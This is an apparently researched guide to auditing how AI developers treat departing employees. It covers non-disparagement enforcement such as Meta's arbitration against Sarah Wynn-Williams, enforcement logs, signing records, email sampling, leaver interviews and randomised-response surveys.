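The best-documented recent case at a company that develops AI does not concern AI. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook (now Meta), left in 2017 with a severance agreement that contained a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a highly critical memoir about her time there. Meta took her to private arbitration, where a paid arbitrator hears the dispute instead of a judge.

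The arbitrator issued an emergency order the day after publication. It required Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book, stop disparaging Meta, and prevent further publication as far as she could. The arbitrator did not decide whether what she had written was true. Her publisher, which had never signed the agreement, kept selling the book, and it became a bestseller.

Meta had little success suppressing the book but more success silencing its author. In September 2025 the British MP Louise Haigh told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty each time she broke the order and was close to bankruptcy. Meta replied that the $50,000 applied to each material violation of the agreement she had signed, and that she had not yet had to pay anything.

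Meta could therefore have truthfully said, at that point, that it had not sued her over the book or collected any money from her. An auditor who searched only court records for lawsuits would have missed the most serious action a company can take on such a clause short of suing. The case became public because she was well known and Meta publicised the ruling.

Meta acted on an agreement that was nearly eight years old. An audit of people who left in 2025 would not have included Wynn-Williams, so the auditor has to ask about every letter and filing the company sent during the audit period, regardless of when the recipient left.

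### What should a log of enforcement contain?

A company that says "We have never enforced it" may mean that it has never sued, never won, or never cancelled anyone's units. OpenAI's statement that it had never taken back vested equity may well have been accurate while its human resources staff were still warning leavers that they could lose it. So the auditor should first ask the company to state in writing which actions its claim covers.

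The auditor then asks for a log of every letter, threat and reminder that the company or anyone acting for it sent to a former employee. The log should include even polite reminders, as the experiment with the recruiters showed. It should also include decisions the company never announced, such as leaving a critic off the list for a tender offer. The table shows the log's columns and Ruth's entry.

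| Column | What the company records | Ruth's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When it sent the message or made the decision | 3 March |
| Leaver | A code, and the date they left | L-07, left 12 September |
| Sender and approver | Who wrote it, and who authorised it | Outside law firm, general counsel |
| Form | Letter, email, call, equity decision, arbitration or lawsuit | Letter by email |
| Trigger | What the leaver had done | Podcast interview, 3 February |
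| Provision | The clause, and the version of the document | Non-disparagement clause, separation agreement |
| Demand | What the leaver had to do, and by when | Have the episode taken down within five days |
| Consequence | What the company said might follow | Lawsuit, damages, legal fees |
| Exceptions | Whether it mentioned the right to go to regulators | No |
| Outcome | What the leaver and the company did next | Episode removed, no lawsuit |
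| Copy | Where the company keeps the original | Legal department |

The trigger column is the most useful because it separates letters like Hugh's from letters like Ruth's. It is also the easiest to fill in misleadingly. A company could enter "disclosure of confidential information" for Ruth, so the auditor should read the letter itself and listen to the interview.

### How can an auditor tell whether the log is complete?

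Ruth's former employer might hand over an empty log in good faith, because human resources would probably compile it, while Ruth's letter is in the files of the legal department and a law firm. The main risk is that letters are missing from the log, and checking its entries against the originals would not reveal that. The auditor has to start from other records and check whether the letters in them appear in the log.

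Companies may forget or play down lawsuits that could cost them money, so financial auditors don't rely on management's list. Instead, they use an inquiry letter, in which management sends the list to the company's outside lawyers and asks them to tell the auditor directly about anything that is missing or that they see differently. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2505*, the auditor can't give the accounts a clean opinion if a lawyer refuses to provide the information.

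The financial version would miss most demand letters to leavers. It is mainly about claims that could cost the company money, whereas these are claims the company is making against someone else. It also allows both sides to ignore matters too small to affect the accounts, and a $2,700 letter is always too small. So the company should send a different request, for example:

> Northgate Audit is checking our statement that we do not act against former staff who criticise us. We enclose a list of every letter, call and filing you made on our behalf to a former employee in the past two years. Please tell Northgate directly whether the list is complete, and add anything it lacks, however minor, including letters you drafted and we sent.

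The last sentence is needed because a company can have a law firm write a letter and then send it under the name of someone in human resources.

The auditor should use the company's payment records to choose which law firms receive the request. If the legal department supplies the names, it may list its usual employment lawyers and forget the media specialists it hired once for Ruth. Some lawyers will answer cautiously, since American firms customarily limit what they tell auditors. Legal privilege may protect their advice to the company, but it's much harder to argue that it protects a letter they sent to the other side.

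The auditor can use legal invoices to check both the log and the lawyers. Firms that charge by the hour normally describe each piece of work, so a March bill might include "Draft letter to former employee re podcast, 2.4 hours". The auditor can search two years of bills for words such as "former employee", "cease" and "disparagement", then ask for the letter behind each result. The company may black out parts of the descriptions that reveal legal advice, but the date, the firm and the hours still show that the firm did some work.

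Law firm invoices won't show messages from in-house lawyers, managers or the team that runs the equity plan. To find these, the auditor can get former employees' private email addresses from payroll and search the company's outgoing mail for them. A phone call in which a former manager says "I'd be careful if I were you" won't appear in any of these records, so only the person who left can report it.

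Former staff's own copies of letters are the most independent evidence, provided the company has signed a release that lets people share them. They also let the auditor estimate roughly how many letters are still missing. Suppose the log contains 12 letters and former staff send the auditor eight, six of which are in the log. If those eight are typical, the log contains about three-quarters of all letters, so the total is about 12 ÷ 0.75, or 16. The auditor has seen 14 of them, the 12 in the log and two more from former staff, so about two are probably still missing.

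With so few letters, the estimate is very rough. It also assumes a leaver is equally likely to share a letter whether or not it is in the log. That may be wrong, since the people with the most frightening letters may be the least willing to reply. But the two extra letters are enough to show that the log was incomplete, although the company had presented it as complete.

### When does an empty log mean something?

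If every check confirms that the company sent no letters, its claim is accurate, but this may be because nobody dared to break the clause. To find out, the auditor has to count the leavers who publicly criticised the company during the period and see what happened to them.

If a company sent legal letters to one critic in five, there would be a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of three critics had received one, so finding three who hadn't is weak evidence about the company's habits. The chance falls to 11% with ten critics and about 1% with 20. These figures assume that the company treats every critic alike. In practice it may leave a famous critic alone and write to an obscure one, so the auditor should include obscure critics in the count.

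Google's claim would currently rest on its treatment of very few people. The two researchers who resigned in October are the obvious first cases, but sending Liguori a legal letter amid so much press coverage would have been very bad publicity. Google's treatment of former staff who criticised it before October 2026, when few outsiders had heard of the clause, would be much better evidence of whether it ever used the clause.

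## What can scripts, emails and signing records prove?

Few leavers hear from a law firm, but almost all have an exit meeting and get an email with something to sign. An auditor can use the records of these exchanges to check whether human resources gives leavers the time and answers that their contracts suggest.

The company holds nearly all of these records, so they are quick to collect, but someone at the company can choose which ones the auditor sees.

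### What regulators look at besides the policy

US prosecutors have a similar problem when a company under criminal investigation points to its compliance programme, the rules and staff meant to keep it within the law. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions to help them find out whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. It calls a programme that exists mainly in documents a "paper program".

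Several of the department's questions fit an audit of departures, though it didn't write them for that purpose. Prosecutors ask whether the company has practices that "tend to chill" reports of misconduct, which could include an email about equity even if the contract is harmless. They also ask how the company tests its controls and whether the testing includes interviews with employees and outsiders. They suggest checking a hotline by tracking one report from start to finish, and an auditor might follow Ruth's departure in much the same way. The document gives no sample sizes, and the department warns that its questions are not a checklist.

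In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has shown how to do such a check with files. Its *Thematic Review* (2023) examined how law firms handled non-disclosure agreements after workplace complaints. The SRA surveyed 150 firms that did employment work, then visited 25 of them to interview staff and read files. It chose the 25 from the firms most active in this area, according to an SRA news release.

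Some of the files contradicted the interviews. A solicitor at one large firm said someone always reviewed the first draft of an agreement before it went out. The SRA then read one of the firm's agreements, which lacked some of the exceptions it should have had, and found no evidence on file that anyone had reviewed it. Another firm said it had no vulnerable clients, but one of its files concerned a client with alcoholism and mental health problems.

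The SRA was mostly satisfied with the wording of the agreements. It found no direct evidence that solicitors had drafted them to stop people from reporting misconduct, and none of the 25 firms had ever taken action over a breach. It was more concerned about the signing process. Employers typically gave people seven days to sign, and in one case a solicitor drafted an agreement and the parties signed it within a day. Several files had no note of any advice given to the client by phone.

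The review doesn't give the number of files or explain how the SRA chose them, so readers can't turn "several" into a percentage. This is its main weakness as a model. It also covers British law firms and their clients, where vested equity rarely comes up. But the SRA used the findings to write a new warning notice for solicitors in 2024. Since January 2023 it has also responded to reports of NDA misuse with 11 letters of advice, six warnings, six rebukes and one fine, according to Legal Futures' *SRA takes action in 24 cases of alleged NDA misuse*.

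### Scripts, checklists and template emails

Exit meeting scripts and covering email templates are evidence of what the company meant its staff to do. A bad template is strong evidence because it affects everyone who receives it. If the contract allows 21 days to sign but the template email contains "please sign within 7 days", the auditor has found a company-wide problem.

The auditor should ask for every version that staff used during the audit period, with dates and authors, and then ask each representative to open the file they work from, which may not be the official one. In one of the SRA's cases, a large firm kept an up-to-date bank of templates, but a solicitor mistakenly copied an agreement from an old file. The agreement concerned an employee accused of a serious crime, and it had no explicit exception for going to the police.

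Many firms could not have caught such a mistake. Of the 21 firms that gave the SRA their templates, 11 had not put a version date on them. One large firm took it "on trust" that its solicitors used the current version. Another kept a table on the front of its template with the date, clause, author and reason for every change. A table like this is a good thing to ask an AI developer for.

A script can mislead because representatives ignore it or because someone wrote it for the audit. The file's edit history can show when it was written. If human resources created the script two weeks after the auditor's first letter, it is weak evidence of what leavers heard last year. Completed checklists can mislead too. A tick beside "equity explained" doesn't show what the leaver was told, and ten ticks entered in the same minute suggest that nobody was filling in the list as the meeting went along.

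An auditor can check whether the company supplied all its templates by comparing them with emails that leavers received. If six leavers' emails contain the sentence "We need this back to finalise your equity record" and none of the supplied templates do, a template is probably missing, because six emails are unlikely to share that wording by chance.

AI developers may also use their own models to write these emails or answer leavers' questions. The auditor then needs the instructions given to the model, which are a kind of script, and the saved replies. The US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on 3 December 2026 for judging compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Robinson (2026) reported in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* that prosecutors will ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what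 people told an AI system to do and what it did.

The memo also asks prosecutors to examine whether a company acted reasonably if it chose an AI service that doesn't store prompts and replies. According to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, the memo creates no new legal obligations. It is about crime rather than departures, but its question about storage is useful to an auditor too. If a chatbot told a leaver that their units depended on signing and nobody kept the reply, the only evidence would be any screenshot the leaver took.

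### Signing logs

Online signing services normally keep a log for each document, recording when the company sent it, when the recipient opened and signed it, any reminders, and the date the link expired. Ruth's log would show that her link lasted seven days and that she signed on the sixth. Software writes these entries automatically, usually before anyone has thought of an audit, so they are harder to alter or delete than emails in a folder.

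The log doesn't always show how long someone had to decide. Human resources may have emailed the text two weeks before sending the link, giving the leaver more time than the log shows. If a link expires and the company issues another, the log for the signed copy might show a link sent on Monday and a signature on Tuesday, even though the leaver had held out for two weeks. A fast signature doesn't prove pressure either, since some people are happy with the terms.

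The auditor should therefore ask for a full export, including documents that expired, that the leaver declined or that the company withdrew. An administrator should run it while the auditor watches. The auditor can then check the leavers in it against payroll. If payroll lists 200 leavers and the export has documents for only 194, the auditor needs an explanation for the other six. They may have signed on paper or negotiated through lawyers, or the company may never have offered them anything.

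### How to draw the email sample

Individual emails are the best written evidence of how the company treats someone who hesitates. They are also easy to select misleadingly, because a company with 200 leavers can probably find 20 very polite threads. The auditor should control the selection from the start:

1. Get the list of everyone who left during the period from payroll, not from human resources.
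2. Draw a random sample from that list, say 40 of the 200, without letting the company choose or swap names.
3. Add every other leaver who had a dispute, asked for more time or refused to sign. Expired links, the legal department's case list and a search of the mailboxes will help to find them.
4. Ask the IT department, rather than human resources, to export each leaver's correspondence with human resources, legal, the equity team and their manager. The export should cover both work and private addresses, and run from the notice of departure to at least three months after the last day.
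5. Read each thread from beginning to end, with attachments.
6. Keep the random cases and the added cases apart when reporting percentages.

A single email can mislead an auditor if a later one takes it back. For example, "Of course, take the time you need" looks generous on its own, but a message sent two days later says, "Just to flag that we can't confirm your units until we have this."

Mixing the two groups would distort the figures. Suppose nine of the 40 random leavers (22.5%) asked for more time, and the auditor added 11 others because they had asked too. The combined figure would be 20 of 51 (39%), but only because the auditor had looked for people who asked. The added cases are useful for showing how badly things can go, while the random sample is useful for showing how often they do.

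The auditor can't read every message that the other leavers received, so they should search for words instead. These terms are a starting point:

| Subject | Search for | Wording that a search could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | vested, units, shares, tender, cancel, forfeit, eligible, "could affect", "could impact" | "what you've built up here" |
| Deadlines | expire, extension, "more time", "7 days", "seven days", "by Friday", lawyer, solicitor, "final offer" | "we'd love to wrap this up" |
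| Secrecy | confidential, existence, disparage, colleagues, "not discuss", "between us" | "best to keep this simple with the team" |
| Moving to a call | "call me", "quick call", offline, "easier to explain", "rather not write" | A calendar invitation with no text |

The random sample can show how well the search works. Suppose the auditor reads the 40 threads and finds ten warnings about equity, but the search terms would have found only eight. The search probably misses about a fifth of such warnings elsewhere, so the auditor should add the wording it missed and run it again. A search's recall is the share of relevant items it finds. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors to ask how companies measure the recall of their own data tools.

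### An example with 40 leavers

Suppose all 40 people in the random sample received an agreement made from the same template, which allows 21 days to sign. An auditor reviewing only the contracts would probably find nothing wrong, since 21 days is the American minimum for older workers.

The covering emails asked 12 of the 40 leavers (30%) to sign within seven days. Nine people asked for more time, and three got it. The auditor can report four measures: the days stated in the contract, the days stated in the email, the days each leaver took to sign after receiving the final text, and the share of extension requests granted. For the days taken, the table gives the median, which is the middle value when signers are ordered by how long they took.

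| Measure | No shorter date in the email (28 leavers) | Email asked for seven days (12 leavers) | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days stated in the contract | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Days stated in the email | 21, or none | 7 | 7 for 30% of leavers |
| Median days taken | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Never signed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Asked for more time | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Got more time | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Share of extensions granted | 100% | 14% | 33% |

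The company granted a third of the requests for more time. Both people who already had 21 days got an extension, compared with one of the seven who had been told to sign in a week. The counts should always appear beside the percentages, because one more extension in the seven-day group would have doubled its rate.

The auditor drew the 40 at random from 200 leavers, so probably between about 18% and 45% of all leavers, or roughly 36 to 90 people, got a seven-day email. Even at the low end, the statement "our leavers get 21 days" would be inaccurate.

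A leaver who notices that the email gives seven days and the contract gives 21 has a good reason to follow the shorter deadline, because missing the real one could be very expensive. Human resources could reply that seven days was only a request, and that may be right as a matter of contract. The wording of the emails also matters, since "please try to sign by Friday" is milder than OpenAI's reply to the leaver who asked for another week. The auditor should therefore copy out the exact wording for each of the 12.

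The auditor should also check who sent and received the 12 emails. If one coordinator sent ten of them by reusing an old message, carelessness is the most likely explanation, as with the solicitor who copied an old file. If three coordinators sent them and nine of the 12 went to safety researchers, the company has much more to explain. The auditor can also record where each leaver worked, since legal minimums vary by location and may change. Littler's *New York Legislature Advances New Restrictions on Severance Agreements* reports that the state's legislature has passed a bill that would add procedural requirements for releases in severance agreements, though the governor has yet to sign it.

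### Requests for more time

A company that grants every extension is much less worrying than one with the same deadline that refuses them all. The auditor should ask for each request, the reply and the reason for any refusal. If the company granted some requests and refused others, whoever made the decisions should be able to explain why.

It is hard to interpret a file that contains few requests for more time. Leavers may have had plenty of time, or they may have thought that asking would annoy the people who controlled their equity. Some also ask through a lawyer, and an auditor who searched only the leavers' own emails would miss those requests. One law firm told the SRA that employers often want to give its clients just two days, and that it always cites the ten days recommended by Acas.

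An auditor can check the file of requests against the signing log. Suppose the company sent five people a second link after the first expired, but the file has requests from only three of them. The other two either let the link lapse or asked by phone. Someone who had seven days to sign but signed on day twelve got more time in practice, even if nobody wrote it down.

Extra time helps a leaver more if they can afford advice, so the auditor should also record what the company offers towards legal fees. In the files the SRA read, British employers typically offered between £250 and £750. One solicitor who worked alone told the SRA that a director at a firm charges £300 an hour, so £250 would buy 50 minutes. Another thought that nobody could advise a leaver properly in less than two and a half hours.

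### What human resources and legal wrote to each other

Emails to leavers show what the company told them, but not why. Internal chat may show who chose the seven-day limit, whether anyone objected, and whether mentioning equity was one person's idea or an instruction. If a coordinator wrote, "She wants two more weeks, do we bring up the units?" and a lawyer replied, "Yes, but by phone," that exchange would be better evidence of the company's intentions than all its templates.

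The auditor should ask for messages between the people who handled each sampled departure, from the notice of departure until the leaver signed or refused. The auditor also needs a list of the channels staff use, including private groups and apps on personal phones. The Department of Justice has prosecutors ask what deletion settings each channel allows, whether staff move work messages from their own phones to company systems, and whether the company has disciplined anyone for failing to comply.

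Chat messages are easy to misread because people joke, exaggerate and suggest ideas that their colleagues reject, and part of a conversation may have happened in person. A message proposing a threat is evidence that a threat was made only if the auditor can connect it to something a leaver then received. For example, the lawyer's "by phone" would be much stronger evidence if the calendar showed a call to that leaver an hour later.

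The company will probably withhold some messages as legal advice, and it may be entitled to. But copying in a lawyer doesn't automatically make a message privileged. The auditor can ask for a list of the withheld messages with their dates, senders, recipients and general subjects, which should at least show how many there are.

Gaps can also reveal an incomplete export. If human resources and legal normally exchange about 60 messages a week, and the export has none from the week in which Ruth asked for more time, someone should explain why. Other clues are replies to messages that aren't in the export and emails with phrases such as "as I mentioned on chat".

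Automatic deletion may be an innocent explanation for missing messages. A company that has for years deleted chat messages after 30 days isn't hiding its exit practices in particular, although the auditor should still report that the evidence is gone. Shortening that period after learning of the audit would look much worse. On the first day of the audit, the auditor should ask the company to suspend deletion.

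### Warnings that nobody wrote down

A careful representative can give the whole warning by phone. The calendar will usually show that a call took place, how long it lasted and who joined. In the example of the 40 leavers, suppose four of the six people refused more time signed within a day of a call from human resources, and the company has no notes of the calls. The pattern is a good reason to ask those four what they heard, but it doesn't prove that anyone threatened them. They may have asked a simple question on the call and been satisfied with the answer.

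Follow-up emails can show more closely what was said on a call. Some leavers write to the representative afterwards, for instance "Thanks for explaining that I might not be able to sell my units if I don't sign." If the representative replied "No problem" instead of correcting this, the email is strong evidence of what they said. It is weaker evidence if they didn't reply, because people ignore emails for many reasons.

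Leavers may also have notes, or messages they sent to a partner or friend on the evening of the exit meeting. A timestamped message is better evidence than notes written months later, after the leaver had read about OpenAI in the news. Some video-meeting software makes transcripts or summaries, so the auditor should ask whether any exist. An automatic summary can garble a conditional like "you might lose them if you don't sign", so the recording is much better evidence if the company kept it.

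Missing notes don't mean much on their own. One firm told the SRA that it often discussed drafts by phone because matters moved quickly. If regulated solicitors leave gaps in their files, it isn't surprising that a busy human resources team does too.

A script that doesn't mention equity doesn't prove that representatives never use equity to get signatures, though an employer could present it as evidence. The script for Ruth's exit meeting didn't mention equity, but she asked about her units, as almost anyone with $1.2 million at stake would, and the representative had to answer. When the script has no answer, representatives make one up or repeat what a colleague taught them.

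An auditor can ask each representative separately what they tell a leaver who asks what happens to vested units without a signature. If four people give nearly identical answers that appear in no script, they probably learned them from the same source, perhaps a training session or an older script. The auditor should look for earlier versions with a since-deleted line about equity, because staff may still be using it from memory. It would be far more reassuring to find a script with the answer "You keep your vested units and can sell them on the same terms whether or not you sign" and an instruction to email the leaver the same sentence.

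## How should leavers be interviewed, and how many?

Some warnings survive only in a leaver's memory, so the auditor has to talk to leavers even at a company with excellent records.

Most companies already interview people who are leaving, but the notes are of limited use to an auditor. The interviews usually happen too early, and the interviewer usually works for the department that handles the exit papers.

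### The company's own exit interviews

*Making Exit Interviews Count* (Harvard Business Review, 2016) surveyed 188 executives and interviewed 32 senior leaders. Three-quarters of the companies held exit interviews with at least some leavers. Of those companies, 70.9% had human resources conduct the interviews, 19% had the leaver's direct supervisor do it, and 1% hired outside consultants. A leaver with a complaint about human resources would therefore probably have been interviewed by that department.

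In *Human Resource Practitioners' Perceived Usefulness of the Exit Interview Process*, Johns surveyed 57 Australian practitioners, and 87.5% said the interview took place on the last day of work. Ruth received her separation agreement on her last day, so an interview then would have been too early for her to mention the refusal of extra time or the demand letter. Nearly half of the practitioners (47.8%) said a transcript went on the employee's file. Among organisations that didn't interview everyone, 63.6% interviewed only people who had chosen to leave. This excludes dismissed staff, who are the most likely to get a severance agreement. These percentages are rough, because Johns asked ten practitioners to pass the survey on to their contacts.

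About 90% of the practitioners thought that leavers were at least somewhat honest. The leavers in Johns's *Exit Interviews* were more guarded than this suggests. Johns interviewed ten people who were resigning from a publishing company in Sydney, and all ten were careful not to damage their relationships there. One wanted a reference from his manager, another thought she might return, and all of them worried about the colleagues they were leaving behind. Seven still considered the exit interview a good way to raise complaints, but Johns worked in the company's human resources department, so some may have been guarded in that answer too.

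Someone leaving an AI developer has the same reasons for tact, and may also have a million dollars of equity that the company controls.

### Asking again after people have left

A study of trainee air traffic controllers suggests how much an exit form can miss. In *A Sex Comparison of Reasons for Attrition*, Mathews, Collins and Cobb (1974) matched 56 women who had left the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with 56 men who had also left and were similar in age, job and experience. They then compared the reasons on the official resignation forms with the reasons that 102 of the 112 later gave by phone.

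Nobody had mentioned discrimination or inadequate training on the forms, but by phone, nine of the 50 women (18%) gave sex discrimination as a reason for leaving, and 11 of the 102 people blamed inadequate training. Family reasons stayed fairly stable between the form and the follow-up. "Another job" and "personal" reasons did not, which makes sense, because people write these when they'd rather not explain.

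The comparison is imperfect because Mathews and colleagues found forms for only 66 people, and because a conversation brings out more than a box on a form. The interviewers also worked for a research institute within the FAA, so they were not outsiders. But they did not manage the personnel files, and the leavers no longer needed anything from their old supervisors. A true outsider asking about equity might learn even more, or might meet more suspicion.

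### What factory audits show about where to talk

Auditors of clothing and electronics factories have far more experience of interviewing people whose employers want them to give favourable answers. They check pay, hours and safety, and usually interview some workers during the visit. At most of the worksites in Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021), workers described how employers or recruiters had covered up possible violations. An inspection consultant's blog post, *The Value of Worker Interviews during Social Compliance Audits*, says that managers typically brief all workers before an auditor arrives, and that some promise a bonus.

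The usual remedy is to interview workers away from the factory, but that takes time. Auditors told Human Rights Watch that pressure to cut costs made it harder to conduct these interviews and follow up leads, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

A few comparisons suggest what on-site interviews miss. Labor Solutions' *How the WELL Survey Uncovered Hidden Risks Missed by Audits* describes a survey of workers at more than 50 electronics suppliers that had already passed traditional audits. At 35% of them, workers reported paying illegal recruitment fees. Labor Solutions sells the survey, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* compares audit firms' findings with investigations by the Worker Rights Consortium, which interviews workers off site and takes no commissions from suppliers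 or brands. In one Thai case, court proceedings made the audit documents public, and they differed sharply from what workers had told journalists.

None of these organisations randomly assigned workers to interviews inside or outside the factory, so they can't show how much the location alone matters. A survey of Bangladeshi garment workers in their communities suggests that interviewing people off-site isn't enough to get them to report their own mistreatment. 20% of workers said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1% said they had suffered it. Underreporting doesn't explain the whole gap, since a whole production line can witness one slap. But for sexual harassment the figures were 11% and 0%, even though somebody must have suffered the harassment that others witnessed. An auditor should therefore ask leavers what they know about other people's exits as well as their own.

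In interviews with people who have left an AI developer, the company's involvement is a greater danger than the location. Interviewing a leaver at home does not remove that danger if human resources chose them, set up the call and can see the recording.

### Finding every leaver

The auditor should start with payroll, as with the email sample, but payroll can omit contractors whom an agency pays. The IT department's list of closed accounts will help find them. Suppose payroll at Ruth's former employer shows 48 leavers in a year and IT closed 63 accounts. The other 15 accounts are 12 contractors' accounts and three test accounts, so the auditor has 60 people to contact.

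Contractors rarely have equity, but they may have signed a confidentiality agreement and be hoping for another contract. The interview list should also include dismissed staff, whatever the company thinks of them.

The auditor should handle all contact with leavers, and can send the interview invitation with the written release for the audit. If human resources sends the invitations or books the calls, it learns who accepted, and leavers can anticipate this.

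The company's contact details may also be out of date. A team led by economists phoned workers at two garment factories using numbers from the employer, and surveyed only 63% of the people it tried. Most of the rest never answered, while 96% of those it reached agreed to take part. The FAA researchers, who wanted particular people and could not replace them, surveyed 91%. An auditor can try a private email address, a letter and a professional networking site before giving up on a leaver.

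Both sides need to check whom they are talking to. The inspection consultant points out in a blog post that an auditor who meets workers off site may not know whether they work at the factory. Northgate can ask Ruth for her start date and compare it with payroll records. Ruth can call Northgate back on a number from its website.

### Interviewing each leaver twice

An auditor who interviews a leaver two or three weeks after the last day can ask about the deadline, the phone calls and the exact words used while the leaver still remembers them. By then most people will have signed or refused. If someone is still deciding, the auditor shouldn't advise them on what to do, but can tell them they may want a lawyer.

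The later interview covers what happened after the person left. Ruth's demand letter came nearly six months after she left, and other leavers may not discover that they can't sell their units until a tender offer opens. A call about nine months after departure, or just after the next tender offer, would catch both problems. It will still miss some letters, since Meta acted against Sarah Wynn-Williams almost eight years after she left, so the auditor should leave a contact address that will still work years later.

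A company that knows an auditor will phone its next leaver has a good reason to treat that person generously. People who left before the company agreed to the audit therefore give better evidence of its normal practice, even though their memories are older. One longer interview is usually enough for these earlier leavers, ideally with their email open during the call.

### A question guide

The auditor should ask everyone the same questions, starting with broad ones. A question like "Did they threaten to cancel your units?" reveals what the auditor is looking for. An angry leaver may agree too readily, and a precise one may say no if the representative said only that signing late "could affect" the units.

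If Northgate asks Ruth what happened in her last two weeks, she will probably mention that the representative told her she would keep her units once the paperwork was done. The auditor can then ask what the exact words were and what she took them to mean. The notes should mark which facts she raised herself and which came up only after a specific question.

| Subject | Question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
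| The exit as a whole | What happened in your last two weeks? | Who spoke to you about leaving, and what did each of them say? |
| Beliefs | What did you think would happen if you signed nothing? | Where did you get that idea? |
| Deadline | When did you first see the final text, and when did you have to return it? | Did you ask for more time or see a lawyer? What reply did you get? |
| Equity | What did anyone tell you about your units, or about selling them? | Was that in writing, in a meeting or by phone? Have you been able to sell since? |
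| Secrecy | Is there anything about your exit that you think you may not discuss? | With whom? Who told you so? |
| Letters | Since you left, has anyone contacted you for the company about something you said or might say? | What did they want you to do, and what did you do? |
| Effect | Have you decided not to say something because of any of this? | Would you have said it to a journalist, a regulator or a former colleague? |
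| Other leavers | Do you know of anyone whose exit went differently? | How do you know? You needn't name them. |
| Good treatment | Did anyone tell you that you were free to speak, or make things easier for you? | Who, and when? |
| Documents | Could you find the covering email, the agreement and any notes or messages from that time? | Can you read me the date on that one? |

Asking about beliefs lets an auditor distinguish leavers who signed because a company representative warned them from leavers who signed because a friend had told them about OpenAI. Both groups kept quiet because they feared for their equity, but only the first group's accounts are evidence that this company pressured anyone.

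The secrecy question lets a cautious leaver answer "yes" without revealing anything. If the company has signed the release, the auditor can show the leaver the sentence that covers them. If it hasn't, the auditor should record the answer and not press, because pressing would mean asking the leaver to break a contract.

The auditor should ask for documents at the end of the interview, because asking for proof at the start can sound like disbelief. They should ask only for exit papers and messages, and tell leavers not to send research or code.

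A warm manner probably helps less than interviewers hope. The economists who surveyed the garment workers had some interviewers chat about family and hobbies before the sensitive questions, and found no significant rise in reports of harassment. The chat may even have discouraged some men from reporting it, though the sample of men was too small to be sure.

### How many leavers are enough?

Suppose the company put pressure on six of the 60 leavers, and Northgate interviews 20 people at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the six is the chance that all six fall among the 40 whom Northgate didn't pick:

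(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36 × 35) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56 × 55) ≈ 7.7%

That figure assumes every pressured leaver will say so. If each is only 50% likely to speak up, Northgate could interview one or more of them and still hear nothing about pressure. Counting those cases, the chance of finding no sign of pressure at a company that had pressured a tenth of its leavers rises to about 33%.

| Leavers interviewed, out of 60 | Chance of hearing nothing if all six would speak up | Chance if each speaks up half the time |
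|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 59% |
| 20 | 7.7% | 33% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| 60 | 0% | 1.6% |

Pressure on very few people is much easier to miss. If the company had pressured only two leavers, perhaps both safety researchers, a random sample of 20 would include neither of them 44% of the time, even if everyone interviewed was frank. Twenty reassuring interviews therefore can't support the statement that the company doesn't pressure leavers, because it could still have pressured six people the auditor didn't interview.

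The right-hand column also assumes that the six decide independently whether to speak. If they all received the same frightening letter, they may all keep quiet, in which case even interviewing everyone would reveal nothing.

At this size, an auditor can usually interview everyone. If the main interview takes 45 minutes, preparation, notes and documents take another 90, and the later call takes half an hour, each leaver needs two and three-quarter hours. Sixty leavers need 165 hours, which is about four weeks' work for one person. Quirk's, a market research magazine, describes a larger project, done for ordinary management reasons, in which interviewers phoned 300 former employees of one company in 33 states.

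Contacting everyone also protects those who talk, since an invitation no longer singles anyone out. With 200 leavers, the work would take about 14 weeks, and a sample becomes more reasonable. The auditor should then interview everyone who left a safety team, plus the people whose emails it reads, so that it can compare what they say with the records.

### The people who don't reply

Suppose Northgate invites all 60 people, 45 talk to it, and three of them describe pressure. If the other 15 are like those who replied, about one more was probably pressured, for a total of four. But if all 15 stayed away because the company had frightened them, the total is 18. Without assumptions about those 15, the share could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, and the auditor should publish that range beside the figure of three out of 45.

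Northgate can narrow the range by using payroll and signing records to check whether the 15 were mostly dismissed, worked in one team or signed a particular version of the agreement. The auditor should also record why each one wasn't interviewed. Someone who wrote back "My lawyer says I can't" is a bigger worry than someone who moved abroad and never saw the email.

In the garment factories, workers in teams with more reported harassment were about as likely as others to take part, which is mildly reassuring. But most of the workers who didn't take part couldn't be reached, and few had anything like Ruth's secrecy clause.

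The researchers replaced people they couldn't reach with others from the same list. That suited an experiment comparing ways to ask a question. In an audit, replacing people can hide that the leavers with the most to say won't answer, so the auditor should keep every original name in the count.

### A survey that hides who said yes

People may admit something in a survey that they wouldn't admit in an interview, if their answers can't be used as proof against them. In one old method, each person rolls a die in private, says "yes" if it lands on one or two, and otherwise answers truthfully. A "yes" then proves nothing about the person, but because the auditor knows how often dice land on one or two, they can still estimate the share of the group whose true answer is "yes".

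But nervous people often ignore the die and say "no", and once enough of them do, a "yes" looks incriminating again. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a version called hard garbling, in which survey software replaces the die. The software records a fifth of all answers as "yes", whatever the person said, so someone who says "yes" can always blame the software.

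They tried it with 2,245 workers at a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer, who were asked in phone calls outside working hours whether a supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Interviewers put the questions directly to some workers, chosen at random, and explained garbling to others. They told this second group that the system would always record a "yes" as a "yes" but would sometimes change a "no" to a "yes", so at least one in every five responses would be a "yes".

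To recover the true share, they subtracted the automatic answers. If 28% of recorded answers are "yes" and the software forces 20%, the estimate is (0.28 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 10%. After this correction, garbling had raised reports sharply:

| Reported in the past year | Asked directly | Increase with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% |
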